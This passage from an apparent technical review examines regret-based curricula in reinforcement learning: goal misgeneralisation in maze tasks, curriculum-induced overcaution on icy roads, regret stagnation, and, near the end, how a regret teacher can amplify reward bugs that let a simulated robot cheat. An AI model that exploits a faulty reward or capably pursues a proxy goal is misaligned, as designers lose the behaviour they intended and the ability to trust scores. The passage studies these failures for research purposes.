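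Under minimax regret, every policy whose largest regret is within ε of the smallest achievable also gets within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever α and β are. This is because the teacher may choose any mixture of levels, including the deployment mixture, so the student's regret in deployment cannot exceed its regret against the worst mixture. That regret is at most ε when some policy can be optimal on every level.

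Suppose that α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and the best return on every level is 1:

| Policy | Return on ordinary levels | Return on distinguishing levels | Training average | Deployment average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Goes to the cheese, slightly careless | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Goes to the corner | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

The careless mouse and the corner-seeking mouse have the same average training return. A regret-maximising teacher gives the corner-seeking mouse only levels where it scores 0. With ε = 0.01, approximate maximisation of average return allows all three policies, but approximate minimax regret excludes the corner-seeking mouse.

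Neither theorem predicts which policy training will find. The result for average return shows only that a corner-seeking policy can count as good enough. The result for regret nearly restates the objective, since a policy that is nearly optimal on every level is nearly optimal on any mixture of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within ε of the best return on every possible mixture must be an approximate minimax regret policy, but getting training to produce such a policy is difficult in practice.

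The guarantee weakens gradually as the teacher gets worse. If the teacher's levels come within δ of the largest possible regret and the student is within ε of its best response to them, the student's shortfall in deployment is at most ε + δ. But a teacher that never finds a maze that exposes the corner-seeking mouse misses a regret of 1, so δ is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

The guarantee also assumes that the student can see the whole level. Suppose some levels hide the cheese behind one of two doors, and the mouse has time to open only one. Choosing at random gives a regret of 0.5 whichever door is correct, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret, so this regret is irreducible. A minimax regret policy may then have a regret of 0.5 on every other level too, even where the cheese is in plain view, because its largest regret stays the same. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term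 for this gap to their bound. They suggest that the refinement in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) could address it. In their own experiments, the agents saw the whole maze.

### Tests in three grid worlds

All three tasks used mazes of 13 by 13 cells with randomly placed walls:

- In Cheese in the Corner, the ordinary levels had the cheese in the top-left corner and the distinguishing levels had it anywhere.
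- In Cheese on a Dish, only the cheese earned reward, but in ordinary levels it lay on a dish. In distinguishing levels the two were usually apart, and reaching either one ended the episode. The agent's input marked the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn.
- In Keys and Chests, the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key was useful. Distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that valued keys for themselves would waste time collecting extra ones.

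The team compared domain randomization, robust level replay and ACCEL. They set α to 0, 1 and values from 0.00001 to 0.1, then tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator. In each task, all methods trained for the same number of steps, but the regret methods took about twice as long to run because they also scored levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could copy and alter a distinguishing level but could not make one from an ordinary level.

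Replay and ACCEL each ran with two regret estimators. The *max-latest* estimator takes the highest return the student has achieved on a level and subtracts its current average return. The *oracle-latest* estimator replaces that highest return with the best possible return. The team calculated this by finding the shortest path to the cheese or, in Keys and Chests, by checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. The oracle estimator stands in for better regret estimates than are usually available.

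Randomization produced agents with the wrong goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training in Cheese in the Corner and Keys and Chests, and about 1% in Cheese on a Dish. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret method produced agents that generalised correctly at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. ACCEL with the exact regret calculation produced agents that generalised correctly in all three tasks at every positive share α tested, including extremely small ones. With the team's settings for the cheese mazes, α = 0.00001 means roughly 16 distinguishing mazes among about 1.6 million random ones. ACCEL could keep the few it found and fill its buffer with edited copies.

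The agents failed more because they pursued the wrong goal than because they lacked skill. Agents that did badly in the cheese tests still did well on ordinary levels, and on distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish. The regret teachers also chose distinguishing levels more often than the random generator produced them in every setting except Keys and Chests with the max-latest estimator, which fits the explanation.

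Training longer with randomization was a poor substitute for using regret methods. In Cheese on a Dish with α = 0.001, randomization gradually stopped producing dish-seeking agents as training continued past 200 million steps. At lower values of α, even 1.5 billion steps of randomization achieved less than most regret methods did within 200 million.

These thresholds can change with how conspicuous the proxy is. When the team marked the dish only once in the agent's input, all the methods were fairly robust, including randomization at small α. Extra markings made randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret methods, whose buffers still held about the same share of distinguishing levels. Designers may therefore not know in advance how much variety randomization needs.

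The team also ran replay and ACCEL with the worst-case rule instead of regret. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was unreachable in around 80% of the mazes in the buffer at most values of α, compared with about 18% of random ordinary mazes. The agents failed on both ordinary and distinguishing levels.

Even the better agents were not completely reliable. For Cheese in the Corner, the team tested one agent from each training setup with the cheese in 122 positions in the same maze. Agents trained with stronger methods and higher values of α generally reached the cheese in more positions, but some still missed it in certain positions. This evidence comes from one team and three small tasks, and there seem to be no independent replications.

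### Why estimated regret failed in Keys and Chests

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than randomization. The estimated regret on a level is above zero only if the student has done better on that level before. Ignoring discounting, suppose an agent in a distinguishing level collects all 10 keys but has time to open only one of the 3 chests. If it has never opened more, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, although its true regret is about 2. On an ordinary level, the same agent might usually open two chests but have opened three once. Its estimated regret is then 3 − 2 = 1, so the teacher prioritizes the ordinary level.

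Lucky successes are more likely on ordinary levels because chests are plentiful there. On levels with only 3 chests, the agent is unlikely to reach a high return by chance. ACCEL worsens the bias by producing more copies of the levels with inflated scores, whereas replay can only repeat them. When regret was calculated exactly, ACCEL was robust in this task too, so the failure comes from the estimator.

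Rutherford and colleagues showed in other environments that common estimates of regret can be poor. Wrong goals may cause another problem for estimates that rely on the student's value function. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the value function associated reward with the wall at the end of the level. If a similar value function predicted a high return on levels where the coin was elsewhere and the agent always missed it, MaxMC would rank those levels low, even though they expose the wrong goal. The max-latest estimator avoids this error because it uses the returns the student actually earned.

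A learnability teacher would depend on the mouse sometimes finding the cheese by accident. Abdel Sadek and colleagues did not test learnability, so it is unclear how often this would be enough.

### Reaching the levels that expose a proxy

At α = 0, replay has no distinguishing levels to find, and ACCEL's main set of edits could not create any. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tried a version whose last edit could move the cheese anywhere, or change whether keys or chests were scarce. This version filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented the wrong goal even at α = 0. Because the regret score favoured mazes where moving the cheese mattered, the designers only had to allow that edit and did not have to identify the corner as a proxy.

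The choice of edits also mattered when α was positive. In another version, the final edit placed the cheese at random with probability α and otherwise returned it to the corner, so most edited copies of a distinguishing maze became ordinary again. This version did worse than the one that left the cheese where it was. ACCEL's advantage at low α therefore seems to come largely from making edited copies of the rare distinguishing mazes it finds.

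In a further experiment in Cheese in the Corner, the distinguishing levels used in training had the cheese only within a square around the corner. Agents trained with randomization did badly when tested with cheese anywhere in the maze, whatever the size of the square. The regret methods selected more of these restricted levels, and in some cases their agents learned to find cheese throughout the maze. The theorem does not cover this result because the tests included cheese positions absent from the training levels.

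Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the approach could improve as AI systems become more capable, since a more capable teacher should be better at finding or inventing rare, high-regret levels. This is plausible for the search, but the teacher also needs a good estimate of how well an agent could do on the intended task. Keys and Chests shows that a more flexible search can do harm if that estimate is wrong.

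### Behaviour outside the level space

A more basic objection is that good behaviour on every level in the training space does not determine behaviour outside it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite Paul Christiano's 2018 distinction between *benign* failures, where an agent is merely incapable in a new situation, and *malign* ones, where it capably pursues an unintended objective. An agent with low regret on every level in the space could still have malign failures outside it. Langosco and colleagues, citing 2019 work by Hubinger and colleagues, add that complex tasks may contain so many proxies that it is hard to predict which objective a trained system will have.

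*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a general form of the objection. The proof concerns two goals that have the same optimal policies in every training situation but differ sharply in some other situation. If a training method could output any agent that is fully capable in the training situations, it may output one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. This result also applies to a regret teacher, because a student that is optimal for either goal has zero regret on all the available levels. In the game with the yellow line, for example, no selection of mazes with yellow lines would settle whether the agent should follow colour or shape.

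The result shows what may happen but doesn't show how likely it is. It assumes that training does not favour one agent over another when both are equally capable in the training situations. In practice, networks learn some solutions more easily than others, and this may happen to favour the intended goal. A designer who wanted to rely on this would need separate evidence about how the network generalises.

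*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence of this kind. Brown and Young trained 108 agents in mazes to reach objects with a particular colour and shape. Twelve agents trained on a single goal object throughout, and the others trained on one and then a second. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using 276 different pairs, many with colours or shapes the agent had never encountered.

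The agents' choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single preference score for each agent, and for about 90% of held-out pairs, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape generally influenced the choices more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent preferred the yellow gem, which matched the goal's colour, to the line, which matched its shape. A network's preference for one kind of proxy therefore may not carry over to another setup.

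Agents also continued to value features of their first goal after training on a second, even when the second goal did not share them. When the two goals shared a feature, such as colour, agents came to value that feature more strongly and learned less about the second goal's new features. Reversing the order of two such goals could substantially change the agents' final preferences.

For automatic curricula, this suggests that the order of levels may affect an agent's behaviour outside the level space even if the final policy has low regret inside it. A curriculum that begins with easy mazes in which the cheese is always in the corner could leave the agent with some preference for corners. However, Brown and Young did not test regret curricula, and their second-stage mazes did not contain the first goal, so an agent lost no reward by continuing to value it. A regret teacher with access to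 mazes containing both objects would be more likely to select them if the agent went to the wrong one, because that mistake would increase the agent's regret.

The obvious remedy is a larger level space. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that simulators and learned environment models already allow training in a very wide range of situations. If no available level distinguishes the goals, they point to other approaches, such as an agent that detects when a situation is unfamiliar and accepts some penalty to ask an expert what to do. Such an agent need not have trained on a situation that distinguishes the goals, as long as it recognises the situation as new.

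### The reward on revealing levels

Choosing the right levels helps only if the reward on them is right. If the reward is faulty, as in the boat-race example, a regret teacher can concentrate training on the fault. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose that future methods treat the intended goal as uncertain on rare, distinguishing levels and reward safe behaviour despite the uncertainty.

Friedl and colleagues describe a task where this problem is hard to avoid. An AI system trains to judge whether code is correct, using answers from a human engineer. If the engineer is right about all the training examples, "report whether the code is correct" and "report what the engineer would think" earn the same reward. The two goals produce different answers only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Adding such code to the training set would not help if the same engineer marked it,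 because the marks would favour the wrong goal. A teacher that calculated regret from those marks would miss the same faults.

*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) suggests a way to test for omissions in the reward. It treats the designers' intention as a family of separate requirements, each with its own measure and acceptable threshold. The system trains on some of these requirements, and the designers test it on others that they held back. A requirement about a road hazard can carry substantial weight even if the hazard is rare in ordinary driving. Success on the held-back requirements is evidence that the system has learned more than the training criteria. But the test covers only the aspects of the intention that the family represents, a limit similar to that of the level space.

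### Skill in pursuit of the wrong goal

Curricula that make agents more capable without correcting their goals could make matters worse. Abdel Sadek and colleagues attribute this concern to Ngo and colleagues (2024), who argued that a system with robust capabilities and an incorrect goal would use those capabilities to pursue that goal. In a small example of this, the agent that followed the misleading bot lost reward by visiting the spheres in the wrong order when its skills were intact, whereas it got stuck and did little when its input was turned upside down.

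Curricula that vary everything except the feature distinguishing the intended goal from the wrong one are at particular risk of making an agent better at pursuing the wrong goal. For example, an ACCEL editor that can move walls but can't move the cheese from its corner may produce a mouse that reaches the corner through almost any maze. Standard tests would record this as an improvement in robustness. Regret training addresses both poor robustness and wrong goals only if the level space includes levels where the two goals require different behavior.

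Regret does not show whether a failure is harmful. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, mention the work of Abdel Sadek and colleagues among several studies that compare an agent with the optimal policy. They argue that this comparison cannot distinguish a disappointing result from a damaging one, and propose also comparing the agent with a *baseline*, the value obtained if nobody deploys it. An agent that performs below the baseline has done harm. They judge how much harm by using a second, usually much lower reference point, the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to human preferences.

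If the best possible return in a task is 1 and leaving the agent off gives 0.95, a policy that earns 0.90 is worse than having no agent. Its regret is only 0.10, so approximate minimax regret with ε = 0.10 still permits it. In a task where leaving the agent off gives 0, the same return would be a large benefit. The guarantee excludes harm only when ε is no larger than the gap between the best return and the return with the agent off.

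The two cheese tasks cannot measure this difference because their rewards are never negative. A mouse that runs skilfully to the wrong place and a mouse that stands still both score 0. The experiments therefore show that regret curricula can prevent agents from learning some wrong goals, but they provide no evidence about how much damage an agent would do when the curricula fail.

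## Excessive caution, optimism and neglect of ordinary levels

In the cheese experiments the agent could see the whole maze, so a good enough policy could reduce its regret to zero. In many tasks the agent can't see something that matters, such as ice on a road. A regret teacher can then distort the agent's behaviour even when the reward is right. It can make the hidden condition seem more or less common than it is, which makes the agent too cautious or too bold. It can also keep choosing levels where no improvement is possible and neglect ordinary ones where the agent still has a lot to learn.

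### How a curriculum changes the odds

Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, give the example of a self-driving car that must learn to handle icy roads. Ice is rare where the car will drive and hard to spot in advance. A curriculum that favours difficult levels may expose the car to far more ice in training than it will meet later, and the car may learn to drive very slowly even in fair weather.

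Suppose, for example, that driving fast along a stretch of road earns 10 if the road is dry and loses 50 if it has hidden ice, while crawling earns 5 either way. If 5% of stretches are icy, driving fast averages 7 and is the better choice. If the teacher raises the share to 20%, driving fast averages −2, so the reward favours crawling everywhere.

Jiang and colleagues call this *curriculum-induced covariate shift*. Covariate shift is a mismatch between the inputs a system trains on and those it meets in use. Whether it matters depends on what the agent can observe. Let h be the agent's history, meaning everything it has seen and done so far in the episode. The value of continuing with policy π is then proportional to

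Σ P(θ) · P(h | θ) · V(π; h, θ),

where P(θ) is how often level θ occurs, P(h | θ) is the chance of that history on that level, and V(π; h, θ) is the return to expect from there on. If the history fits only one level, the sum has a single term, and changing P(θ) cannot change which policy is best. A driver that can see ice can therefore train on icy roads very often and still drive normally on dry ones. If the history fits several levels, the best action depends on P(θ), which the teacher controls.

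### Apples and bananas

Jiang and colleagues first tested this in a game that ends with a choice between an apple and a banana. Only one fruit is correct on each level, and nothing in the level reveals which. The apple is correct on 70% of levels and earns 3 when it is. The banana is correct on the other 30% and earns 10. The wrong fruit earns nothing. Always choosing the banana is better, because it averages 0.3 × 10 = 3.0, while always choosing the apple averages 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. The two choices would be equally good if the apple were correct on 10/13 of levels, or about 77%. A teacher can therefore reverse the best choice by raising the share of apple levels by only about seven percentage points.

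The minimax regret policy randomizes, picking the apple with a probability of about 0.23. The paper does not calculate this policy, but it follows from the payoffs. If the agent picks the apple with probability x, its regret is 3(1 − x) on apple levels and 10x on banana levels. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which gives x = 3/13.

| Policy | Regret on apple levels | Regret on banana levels | Average return at the true odds |
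|---|---|---|---|
| Always apple | 0 | 10 | 2.10 |
| Always banana | 3 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Apple with probability 3/13 | 2.31 | 2.31 | 2.79 |

Compared with always choosing the banana, the mixture lowers the largest regret from 3 to 2.31 but reduces average return by about 0.21. This hedge makes sense for someone with no idea how often each fruit is correct, but designers who know the odds lose return for no benefit.

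At this equilibrium, the apple would be correct on exactly 10/13 of the teacher's levels. But in the experiment, the share of apple levels under robust replay swung so widely during training that the better choice kept switching between the apple and the banana. The payoffs may explain this. When the student favours the banana, all its regret is on apple levels, so the teacher selects those. The student then learns to choose the apple, which moves the regret to banana levels, and the teacher switches to those.

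The agent also needed skill to cross up to eight rooms and kick down the locked doors between them. After 200 million steps, domain randomization had levelled off at an average return of about 1.0, and robust replay did even worse. Neither method taught the agent to choose the banana consistently. Jiang and colleagues then let replay choose the rooms but kept the apple correct on 70% of levels, which they call *naive grounding*. These agents learned to choose the banana whenever they finished a level, and they solved levels with more rooms. Naive grounding helped less when the true share of apple levels was 50% or 30%, because the teacher then has to shift the odds further to reverse the best choice.

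### Black ice

A second experiment used the car-racing game with invisible ice, on which the car could neither accelerate nor brake. The share of icy sections varied between tracks and averaged about 6%. Each method trained ten agents for 5 million steps, and the agents then drove on Formula One circuits. The table gives the average returns for each method, including SAMPLR, the correction that Jiang and colleagues propose.

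| Ice on the test circuits | Randomization | Robust replay | Replay with naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of sections | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

Robust replay had the lowest average in every row. Under the true distribution, however, it trailed randomization by only 38 points, and each of those two averages has a standard error of more than 20. The comparison with naive grounding is more convincing. Both methods used the same replay algorithm but differed in whether the teacher could influence the ice. Removing that influence raised the return from 543 to 618.

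Replay gave its agents less ice than randomization did, although the example of the crawling car suggests that it gave them too much. Jiang and colleagues think regret was higher on ice-free tracks because these are easier to drive and offer larger returns. Suppose the best possible return is 900 on a dry track and 150 on a very icy one, and the student gets 600 and 0. Its regret is 300 on the dry track and 150 on the icy one, so the teacher chooses the dry track even though the student earns nothing on the icy one.

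This bias would make roads seem safer than they are, so it would probably make agents optimistic. The experiment measured returns, not driving speed, so it is not direct evidence of the habits the agents acquired. But it shows that designers cannot infer the direction of the bias from which levels look difficult. They need to measure how often each hidden condition occurs in the levels the student trains on.

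### Training on icy roads with realistic odds

Naive grounding removes the bias, but it also stops the teacher from seeking out icy tracks. SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched PLR, lets the teacher choose them and corrects what the student learns there. At each step of a replayed level:

1. The algorithm copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator.
2. In the copy, it redraws the ice on all the sections the car has not yet reached, using the true probability of ice given what the car has met so far.
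3. The student learns from the reward and next state that its action produces in the copy.

At the start of a track, the expected share of icy sections is 1/16. If the car finds ice on 10 of its first 20 sections, the estimate rises to (1 + 10)/(16 + 20), or about 31%. On a track where half the sections are icy, the student therefore practices handling skids but learns from outcomes that reflect a 31% chance of ice ahead.

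SAMPLR's agents encountered more ice in training and still matched naive grounding under the true distribution, so the extra ice did not make them overcautious. At 40% ice, they averaged 195, compared with 75 for naive grounding. SAMPLR's advantage was statistically significant at 40%, 60% and 80% ice.

Jiang and colleagues compare the correction to off-belief learning, a method for cooperative games. Teammates who train together can develop private conventions, in which a player's moves carry information that an outsider would miss. A teacher's choices can affect a student similarly, because a student that keeps getting icy roads learns to expect ice. SAMPLR trains the student as though the teacher had drawn the hidden conditions at their natural rates.

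The method needs a simulator that can restart from any exact state, and designers who know the true frequency of the hidden conditions. The experiment supplied both perfectly. Training took 42 hours instead of 24. If designers estimated the frequencies wrongly, SAMPLR would train the agent for the wrong frequencies. Jiang and colleagues mention biased estimates of user demographics as an example.

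They also assume that the curriculum includes every level the agent will meet in deployment. Beukman and colleagues object that a regret-based teacher may stop choosing ordinary levels.

### Regret that practice cannot remove

A teacher can abandon ordinary levels because regret compares the student with the best policy for each level, which acts as if it knew what the level hides. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the expected regret of a policy has two parts:

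(best average return of any single policy − this policy's average return) + irreducible regret.

In the fruit game at the true odds, always eating the correct fruit would earn 0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 10 = 5.1 on average. Without knowing the correct fruit, an agent can earn at most 3.0, so the irreducible regret is 2.1. An agent that always chooses the banana has nothing left to learn about the choice, yet its average regret is 2.1. The regret score alone cannot be used to distinguish this agent from one that loses 2.1 points to avoidable mistakes.

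A regret teacher will therefore favour a level with high irreducible regret over one where the student has smaller regret that practice could remove. Beukman and colleagues call the resulting halt in learning *regret stagnation*. They demonstrated it with a game in which the agent pulls one of 64 levers. The correct lever earns 1 and any other loses 1. The agent's input identifies the correct lever on about half of the randomly generated levels. On the rest, the answer is hidden and the rewards and losses are ten times as large.

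When the answer is hidden, the agent can only guess, and its average return is 10/64 − 630/64, or about −9.7. The best possible return is 10, so the agent's regret stays at about 19.7 however long it practises. When the answer is visible, regret is at most 2, for an agent that always pulls a wrong lever. Selecting for high regret therefore pushes the teacher strongly towards levels with hidden answers.

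Robust replay with exact regret did so almost exclusively. Its agents learned to guess, and they kept pulling levers more or less at random even when the input showed which one was correct. The input also showed whether the answer was hidden, so the agents had enough information to treat the two cases differently. They failed for lack of practice, whereas the agent in the fruit game made errors because it could not identify the correct fruit.

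The same happened in mazes. Half the random levels were T-shaped corridors with a goal hidden in one of two arms, where the correct turn earned 1 and the wrong turn lost 1. Guessing earns 0 on average, so its regret is 1. Regret in an ordinary maze is always lower, because even the quickest solution earns less than 1. Replay trained its agents almost entirely on the T-shaped corridors, and they did poorly in ordinary test mazes.

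In another version, the teacher could blindfold the agent by setting its visual input to zero. Replay then trained almost entirely on blindfolded levels. Surprisingly, its agents could still solve many of the test mazes when they could see.

The last experiment used four simulated robots. On some levels, the robot had to walk forward while the level distorted its movements. On others, it had to guess an arbitrary action and gained or lost 10,000. Beukman and colleagues then tested how well the robots walked without any distortion. The table gives average returns over ten runs, including those for ReMiDi, their proposed remedy:

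| Robot | Robust replay | Worst-case teacher | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Replay and the worst-case teacher trained the robots mainly on the guessing levels, so they had little practice at walking. The differences are much larger than the variation between runs, but they were caused by extreme stakes, with a guess worth 10,000.

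### Refining minimax regret

ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions) trains in stages. The first stage is ordinary robust replay. The next stage starts a new buffer and rejects any level on which the agent's whole episode would look the same as on a level in an earlier buffer. The agent then learns only from the parts of each episode that it can tell apart from the earlier levels, so its behaviour in the earlier situations stays roughly the same. In the lever game, the first buffer covers levels with hidden answers, and the second covers levels with visible ones.

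Beukman and colleagues proved that, if each stage reaches equilibrium, the final policy still satisfies minimax regret. Each new stage leaves regret on earlier levels unchanged and never raises the largest regret on the remaining levels. It may not reach the lowest possible regret on those remaining levels, because the agent must keep its earlier behaviour in situations they share with earlier levels.

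The practical version is less exact. It runs each stage for a fixed time and, in the experiments, used only two to four buffers, whereas the full procedure could need as many stages as there are levels. It also has to determine which observations an earlier level could produce. In the experiments, it calculated this exactly by repeating the agent's actions on every level in the earlier buffers, but in larger environments it would probably have to estimate it.

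### How common is stagnation?

Beukman and colleagues designed their tests to have high irreducible regret, and they acknowledge that such regret has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well on every level. Another is that the usual estimates of regret are inaccurate, so teachers do not reliably pick the levels where true regret is highest. Beukman and colleagues expect the problem to grow as estimates improve and tasks become more complex.

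Estimates have improved since then but can still be wrong in such cases. A student that guesses at the junction of a T-shaped corridor expects a return of 0, then −1 after a wrong turn. MNA, the score from *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, would count this bad luck as a missed opportunity. The older MaxMC estimate can fail there too. Once the student has guessed correctly on a level, its best past return is 1 but its predicted return at the start is still about 0, so the score stays near 1.

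Learnability does not fully avoid the problem either. A student that picks an arm at random succeeds half the time on each T-shaped level, which gives the maximum learnability of 0.25 even though practice cannot help. A student that always turns left would succeed every time on some of these levels and fail every time on the others, so its learnability would be zero on all of them. A learnability teacher could therefore keep choosing levels on which the student hedges by acting at random. Beukman and colleagues did not test such a teacher.

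A teacher can also spread its choices more widely. Monette and colleagues, who note that irreducible regret no longer indicates how much a policy can learn, give their teacher a bonus of α times the entropy of its choices. Maximising the average score plus this bonus makes each level's probability proportional to

exp(score/α).

In the lever game, a student that always guesses has a regret of about 19.7 on a hidden-answer level and 2.0 on a visible one. If the bonus has a weight of α = 1, the teacher would be about 50 million times as likely to choose a given hidden-answer level as a given visible one. With α = 10, it would be about six times as likely, and visible-answer levels would make up roughly a seventh of training if the buffer held equal numbers of both. The bonus can therefore prevent neglect, but only if its weight suits the size of the rewards. Beukman and colleagues make the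 related point that more entropy would help but training would still be inefficient.

A student may stop learning for reasons other than irreducible regret. In *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) found that when students stagnated under several kinds of curriculum, their networks' parameters grew, their internal representations became less varied, and their value predictions became worse at ranking outcomes. Stabilising the student improved its long-run performance and its results on new levels, with the same curriculum rule and no extra play. These network problems can also interact with irreducible regret, because a student's poor predictions affect which levels an adaptive teacher chooses next. Beukman and colleagues' evidence is more specific than a flat learning curve, since they recorded which levels filled the buffer.

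### What minimax regret leaves open

Even a teacher that maximizes regret perfectly may produce agents that hedge in odd ways. Beukman and colleagues describe an agent that bets $100 on which of two levels it is in, after getting a clue that is right 99% of the time. Following the clue earns $98 on average, and the agent would earn $100 if it knew the level, so its regret is $2. Following the clue is the minimax regret policy for the whole game.

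Now suppose the agent applies the same rule after seeing the clue, and considers only its regret from then on. Either level is still possible, and a wrong bet has a regret of $200. The rule ignores probabilities, so the agent bets on each level half the time. An agent that does this after every clue ignores almost conclusive evidence and has a regret of $100 over the whole game. Whether a minimax regret agent hedges sensibly therefore depends on when the designers start measuring regret. This is why ReMiDi changes behaviour only in situations that cannot arise on the earlier levels.

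The rule's choice can also depend on options that nobody takes. Jiang lists this defect among the open problems for these curricula. In the earlier ice-cream example, minimax regret selects the large order. Suppose the vendor gets a fourth option that earns $600 in warm weather and nothing in cold or hot. Its regret in hot weather is $750, so the rule does not select it. But it raises the best possible return in warm weather from $500 to $600, which raises the large order's greatest regret from $200 to $300. The medium order's greatest regret is still $250, so the rule now selects the medium order. In a curriculum, a trick that raises the best possible score on one level could likewise change which policy has the smallest maximum regret. Jiang adds that the effects of this defect in reinforcement learning are not understood.

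On ordinary levels, the more serious problem is that minimax regret requires so little. PAIRED's guarantee does not apply when no single policy can succeed on every solvable level, as when the cheese is hidden behind one of two doors. Minimax regret then only keeps regret on every level within a limit set by the worst level. In the lever game that limit is about 19.7, but no behaviour on the visible levels can have a regret above 2. An agent that reads the answer and deliberately pulls a different lever therefore satisfies minimax regret as well as one that pulls the correct lever.

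Training can produce any of these policies, depending on the network's starting point, chance and what carries over from the levels the teacher chose. The blindfolded agents happened to learn something that helped in ordinary mazes, while the lever-pullers carried over a habit of guessing. Both groups had trained on the highest-regret levels, so only a test on ordinary levels could reveal the difference.

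## Exploiting faulty rewards, simulators and opponents

Overcaution and stagnation can arise even when the reward is correct. A regret teacher can do more direct harm when the reward is wrong on some levels, because it calculates regret from the coded reward. Any behaviour that scores higher than the student's counts as something the student has failed to learn, even if the designers would call it cheating.

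### How regret can amplify a bug

Suppose a simulated robot earns 1 point for delivering a parcel to a shelf. On a few levels the shelf stands against a wall, and a fault in the physics lets the robot push the parcel through the wall and back, scoring the same delivery five times. The table shows the regret of an honest student, one that does the task as the designers intended.

| Level | Best coded return | Honest student's return | Regret |
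|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Faulty | 5 | 1 | 4 |

On the faulty level, the honest student has nothing left to learn about delivering parcels, but its regret is almost seven times as high as on the hard level. A teacher that maximises true regret will keep choosing the faulty level until the student uses the bug. Once it does, its regret there falls to zero and the teacher moves on to the hard level.

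Any training method rewards the exploit when the student happens to find it, but the teacher determines how much the exploit adds to the average return. Under domain randomization, learning the exploit adds only 0.004 if one level in a thousand is faulty, while mastering hard levels adds 0.06 if they make up a tenth of all levels. Under a regret teacher that selects faulty levels, the exploit adds 4 points in every episode.

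The approximate minimax regret guarantee that ruled out the corner-seeking mouse also rules out the honest robot. If a single policy can do best on every level, the guarantee requires the student to come within ε of the best coded return on each one. The honest robot falls 4 points short on the faulty level, so it fails for any ε below 4.

Faulty levels are also likely to be unusual. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inverse Reward Design* that designers may write a reward for particular training situations and make sure that it works in those. In a new situation, such as an unfamiliar type of terrain, maximising the same reward may lead to behaviour that nobody wanted. A teacher that searches thousands of generated levels will reach many that the designers never pictured. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the coded reward only as evidence of what the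 designer wants, interpreting it in light of the situations it was written for, and planning cautiously in new ones. Their results suggest that this can reduce side effects and exploits, but they did not test it with a regret teacher.

### How the bug enters the regret estimate

A practical teacher can respond to a bug only once the bug's payoff affects its estimate of regret. In PAIRED, if the antagonist finds the bug first, it scores 5 while the protagonist scores 1, and the gap of 4 rewards the teacher for building more faulty levels. If neither student has found the bug, the gap is zero. If the protagonist finds it first, the gap is negative, which discourages the teacher from building those levels, although the protagonist may already have learned the exploit.

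With MaxMC, a single lucky episode can cause a faulty level to be replayed often. Suppose that one level in a thousand is faulty, and that the student triggers the bug in one of every thousand attempts at such a level. Under randomization, this happens about once in a million episodes. Under replay, the first lucky episode raises the level's score to about 5 − 1 = 4, and the score stays there because the student's best past return never falls. If the level then ranks first, it has about a 61% chance of selection at each replay under the settings from Jiang and colleagues' maze experiments. Half of all episodes are replays, so the student now plays the faulty level in about 30% of episodes and triggers the bug about once in 3,300, which is 300 times as often as under randomization. If levels were scored by positive value loss instead, the faulty level's score would rise only briefly.

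ACCEL could strengthen the effect by making edited copies of the faulty level. A copy that keeps the shelf against the wall preserves the bug and can also score highly, while a copy that moves the shelf away scores close to zero for a student that does the task as intended, and is discarded. The buffer could therefore fill with variations on the same bug, and the student would learn to exploit it in many different rooms.

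Estimating the best possible return independently of what agents have achieved could prevent this. For their cheese mazes, Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated it with a path-finding algorithm. A similar algorithm for the parcel task, written to follow the intended rules, would give a best return of 1 on the faulty level. The honest robot's regret would then be zero and the cheating robot's −4, so regret would not lead the teacher to choose the level for either robot. However, designers can write such solvers only for fairly simple tasks.

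### How much protection a capped reward gives

If the reward for an episode is 1 for success and 0 for failure, exploiting the bug cannot earn more reward than delivering the parcel properly. A robot that already delivers the parcel every time has zero regret and zero learnability. But if a robot that does not use the bug always fails on a level where the bug would register a success, its regret is 1, higher than on the ordinary hard level. A learnability teacher could also favour such a level once the exploit works about half the time.

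A speed bonus weakens the cap. Under the earlier maze reward of 1 − T/250, an agent that takes a legitimate 100-step route earns 0.60. If a fault lets it pass through a wall and finish in 10 steps, it can earn 0.96, so the legitimate route has a regret of 0.36.

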